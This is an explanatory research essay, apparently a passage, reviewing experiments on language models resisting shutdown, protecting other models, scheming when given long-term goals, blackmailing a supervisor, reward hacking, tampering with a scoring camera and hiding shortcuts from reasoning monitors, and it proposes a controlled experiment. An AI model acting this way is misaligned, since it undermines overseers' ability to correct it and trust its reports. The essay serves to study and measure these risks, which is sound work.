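| The instructions say that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| They also say that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The notice arrives only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so not all of the other 93% of runs in the first condition were attempts at sabotage. Often the model tried to submit its answers early or save its work. It stopped resisting when it had no task left, which suggests that it had resisted in order to finish the task.

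Telling the models they would be replaced made no difference, but this was a weak test of whether such knowledge matters. The researchers added this information to instructions that had already produced 100% compliance, so only a strong wish to survive could have shown up. Adding it to the original, ambiguous instructions would have been more informative. Even a model that resists about 0.3% of the time could comply in 1,000 runs in a row.

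A commenter under the post objected that instrumental convergence predicts that a model will avoid shutdown in order to finish a task. The commenter thought the clearer instructions worked because current models prioritize following instructions over finishing. The reply distinguished a narrow form, in which a model protects its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself that reinforcement learning might produce. The experiment shows no sign of the general tendency. But the commenter was right that the narrow form is also instrumental power-seeking, if the model avoids shutdown because staying on helps with its task.

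Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which resistance did no serious harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

Models sometimes protect other models as well. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California experiments in which models did this more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. This role for knowledge is unsurprising, since a model has to know about another model to protect it. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do tasks that would get another model shut down, while others hid what they were doing (Fortune, 2026). Protecting another model doesn't necessarily give the protector any power. The researchers suggest that models may be imitating the human concern for others that appears in their training data.

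### Does more reasoning raise the rate?

Yufei He and colleagues compared training methods in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). They wrote 76 scenarios, called InstrumentalEval, and had another model judge whether each response proposed or endorsed things like avoiding shutdown or making copies. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason gave such responses more often than models trained mainly on human ratings. But the models also differed in size, data and ability to reason, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

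In *InstrumentalEval*, horvgbor reran the test on GPT-4o, and the judge found such behaviour in 54% of responses. The rate was 95% in scenarios about avoiding shutdown, 85% in those about running several copies, 10% in those about hacking and 0% in those about deception. Each category contained only 10 to 20 scenarios. Still, a single drive for power would have to affect some categories much more than others to produce both 95% and 0%.

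Hoscilowicz (2026) tested six closely related Qwen3 models on the same scenarios in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*. One short instruction encouraged the model to keep control of whatever it needed to finish its task, and another required it to be open and accept being overridden. The table shows how often the judge found instrumental behaviour.

| Model | Told to protect its ability to finish | Told to accept oversight |
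|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, pretraining only | 66% | 24% |
| 4 billion, trained to follow instructions | 72% | 4% |
| 4 billion, trained to reason at length | 82% | 10% |
| 30 billion, pretraining only | 60% | 25% |
| 30 billion, trained to follow instructions | 82% | 3% |
| 30 billion, trained to reason at length | 73% | 4% |

In the models with further training, changing the instruction shifted the rate by 68 to 79 percentage points. Reasoning at length, rather than only following instructions, changed it by at most ten points. Under the first instruction, the rate was higher with reasoning in the small model and lower in the large one. Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few points.

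This is some evidence against a simple link between planning and power-seeking, but the test requires little planning. The model writes only one response, the scenario presents the opportunity, and the instruction nearly tells the model what to choose. If planning is what makes power-seeking possible, extra reasoning should matter most when a model has to discover a source of power that nobody mentioned.

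### Giving a model a long-term goal

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) came closer to varying the conditions independently. They studied *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer doesn't share. In each of 400 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary short task that it could finish honestly. The researchers added or removed a long-term goal, pressure (such as a warning that the agent would be replaced if it failed), hints about how to pursue the goal, and monitoring.

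With none of these, the five agents schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal raised the rate to 74% to 81% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and two Qwen models, and adding pressure to the goal made little difference. The larger Qwen model had four times as many parameters as the smaller one, but their rates were similar, at 79% and 81%.

Ruan and colleagues conclude that explicit goals are the main driver of scheming. But the long-term goals they gave the models were things like self-preservation and influence. The experiment therefore shows that models will often pursue power when given it as a goal. It is much weaker evidence on whether a model with a harmless goal, such as testing more samples, would work out that power helps achieve it.

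Replacing light hints with detailed ones raised o1's rate from 71% to 98%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 63% to 69%. A hint both tells the model about a route and encourages it to take that route, so this result can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of motivation. Telling agents that someone was monitoring their actions, but not their reasoning, raised the rate by about five percentage points in all three closed models. Ruan and colleagues suggest that mentioning monitoring may have drawn attention to the conflict.

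The absolute rates also need caution. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given a goal and a light hint, which favours scenarios where goals have a large effect. A language model judged the runs and could label one as scheming on the basis of the agent's reasoning alone. On runs that people had also labelled, its accuracy and precision were both 83% and it missed no scheming. When no scheming is missed, those two figures can be equal at 83% only if the judge flagged every run in the sample, so the check doesn't show how reliably it recognises a run without scheming. Some of the runs counted in the 22% to 32% may be false alarms.

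### Training on one step at a time

Experimenters can vary the time horizon by changing how far ahead reward counts during training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) did this in *MONA* to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, where an early step looks harmless and pays off only later.

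Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses only

$$r_{\text{now}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out, so the model gets credit for a long-term plan only as far as the overseer can see its merit in advance.

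In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that valid tests earn 1 point. The program then earns 0.6 points on average if the tests are thorough, because those are hard to pass, and 1 point if they are easy. The overseer gives an extra 0.5 points for thorough tests.

| Tests | Reward that ordinary training credits to them | Reward that MONA credits to them |
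|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Too easy | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Ordinary training reinforces the easy tests because of what they make possible later. Farquhar and colleagues found this across ten training runs of each kind. Under ordinary training, the reward rose, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

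The same contrast appeared in two other settings. In one, a model reviewing loan applications could secretly pass itself information that a monitor was supposed to keep out. In the other, an agent in a simple grid world could block the camera used to score it and then be rewarded twice for the same work. The camera case is the closest to power-seeking because the agent gains control over its source of reward.

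Farquhar and colleagues also proved that an agent trained with MONA has an instrumental control incentive only over its present state, reward and approval, while an ordinary agent also has one over all later states and rewards. They point out that the MONA agent may "know" how to carry out a hack and still have no reason to begin it. The experiments with language models fit this. MONA and ordinary training both started from the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the results are good evidence that horizon matters separately from ability, though each episode had only two steps.

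MONA limits only what training rewards, so a model that had picked up a long-range goal from human text could still pursue it. It also doesn't prevent single-step hacks or flattery of the overseer. Multi-step hacking could return when approval depended on outcomes. A model trained this way won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer can't understand, so Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems.

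### Wanting what the grader wants

Motives are harder to vary than instructions. A model motivated to please its *grader* (whatever scores it) behaves just like a model motivated to help the user, as long as the grader rewards helping. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these motives by changing models' beliefs.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often when it believes OpenAI's leadership prefers completion, whereas a reward-seeker should do so more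 often when it believes the grader rewards completion.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to two stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The later model's being better at absorbing documents does not seem to explain this by itself. In 14 coding tests, sensitivity to the grader's preferences tended to grow during training, while sensitivity to the preferences of users, leadership and EU law changed much less when researchers set these against each other. In three models trained to please a known authority, the method also correctly identified that authority. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from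 33 points to 86.

This experiment separates belief from motivation better than the others. In each comparison the model's ability is the same, and only its belief about the grader differs. The comparison between stages is harder to interpret, since the model at a later stage may also know more about graders and plan better.

Documents can also influence a model by describing how it behaves. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents which merely discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack could make it reward hack more or less often. Højmark and colleagues therefore kept descriptions of AI behaviour out of their documents, so that the models had none to imitate.

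### How training spreads a motive it doesn't aim for

Nobody at OpenAI set out to reward an interest in graders. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how such a trait can spread anyway. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, and any trait those outputs share becomes more common with them. For a trait that one can read off the output, the change at each step is

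$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where *s* measures the trait in an output and ω is the factor by which training changes that output's probability. This is the Price equation again, applied to a model's outputs. In tests on a small Qwen model, it closely tracked changes in how often the model gave in to a user's wrong suggestion on arithmetic problems, although only correct answers earned reward.

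The equation describes how a trait spreads but doesn't specify which traits will correlate with reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why traits spread in reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

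Suppose 1,000 training updates are split evenly among the environments. A habit useful in only one environment gets 100 updates of practice if there are ten environments, but only one if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards may get practice in every environment. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model with the same tendency. Even if reward-seeking reasoning starts out very rare, enough variety in training can make it dominate.

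Varied training could replace a model's many narrow habits with one general motive. This is a serious difficulty for the idea that such training makes a model safer by discouraging those habits. The motive would also depend on some knowledge, because a model can't aim to please a grader it can't recognise.

Some changes in motive spread beyond the training task. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its own payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. The model then made more selfish choices in other tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games without being told to.

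A selfish or reward-seeking model needn't seek power. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that the classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode. It therefore has little use for power that would only help it later, though it might tamper with its current score. Redwood Research's later analysis, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes ways motives of this kind could still lead to people losing control, but calls the analysis inherently speculative.

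### Chimpanzees, role-play and silence

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which her trainers took as evidence of real language. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim. The recordings showed that trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim and that much of his signing was repeated requests for food.

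Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming make similar mistakes. Researchers publish striking transcripts, often without a control condition or a clear account of what a more ordinary explanation would predict. They also describe outputs with phrases such as "the model understands that it is scheming". In one well-known experiment, the instructions told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs", so following instructions could explain much of what it did. The critics say they want better experiments because the danger could be serious.

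Their criticism applies strongly to single transcripts, including the one in which Claude 4 blackmailed its supervisor. It applies less to Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment and Højmark and colleagues' paired models, which have good controls.

Role-play is the hardest rival explanation to exclude. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 made threats in 55% of the runs where it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This could mean that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking, or that it acts out the story unless it notices that it is in one. Gemini 2.5 Pro often treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle. When its instructions required it to comply with the notice, it considered whether the notice was part of the puzzle in 89% of the runs in which it did not comply. *AutoHoney* describes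 a more natural test, which plants opportunities to scheme in real software projects.

Most of these studies use a model's written reasoning to interpret its actions, but that reasoning can leave things out. In one training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Højmark and colleagues cite a related result from Anthropic, which found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was attending to grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the model had written nothing about it. Finding no plan to gain power in a model's written reasoning therefore doesn't rule one out.

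A model may also seek power rarely because it lacks the ability to do so. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, argue that a model which fails their 16 tests of stealth and situational awareness is almost certainly unable to do severe harm by scheming, whatever its motives. None of the models they tested reached a worrying level, but the work first appeared in 2025 and doesn't cover the latest models. In October 2026, METR reached a similar view in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.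 If so, the risk could rise as abilities improve even if motives stay the same.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies took one model and varied its planning, its strategic awareness, its time horizon and its goal independently. The coding agent with one machine and a forbidden cluster of a hundred would be a suitable subject, in a sealed test environment. Each factor would have two settings:

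| Factor | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent acts at once | It reasons at length before acting |
| Strategic awareness | Training documents describe the cluster as no faster than one machine | They describe it accurately |
| Time horizon | Only the next ten minutes of work count | The next month counts |
| Goal | A job that extra machines can't speed up | A job that they can |

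This gives 16 combinations. Random assignment would spread other influences evenly across them, and the rule against using the cluster would be worded identically in every run. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% with reasonable confidence, the experimenters would need about 430 runs of each combination, or roughly 7,000 in all. This is feasible, since Google DeepMind ran 1,000 per condition.

The four views make different predictions:

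| View | How often the agent would use the cluster |
|---|---|
| Planning is the source | Much less often without planning, especially if it has to find the cluster for itself |
| The world model is the source | Among agents that plan equally well, mostly according to whether they know what the cluster can do |
| Several conditions are needed together | Often only when all four settings are high, and its motives don't rule it out |
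| Neither ability is needed | Often even without planning or accurate knowledge, if training rewarded similar acts or the agent imitates people who would do it |

Varying one factor at a time can't settle this. Suppose the agent used the cluster in 40% of runs with all four settings high, and in 5% under every other combination. An experimenter who varied only the goal, with the other settings high, would see use rise from 5% to 40% and might conclude that goals explain the behaviour. Another who varied only planning would see the same rise and might attribute it to planning. If any of the other settings were low, neither experimenter would see a change. Ruan and colleagues' result on goals is open to this doubt, because all their agents could already plan and had the relevant knowledge.

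The settings would be hard to separate in practice. An agent that acts at once may still plan inside its network, and removing its reasoning also makes it worse at ordinary work. Experimenters could check for this with harmless tasks that need equally long plans, where failure would suggest weak ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities towards the goal it was given, so a low score would suggest weak motivation.

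The researchers would also have to repeat the whole experiment with routes to power unlike any in the agent's training. If the route were familiar, an agent acting out of habit could use the cluster as often as one that had planned to.
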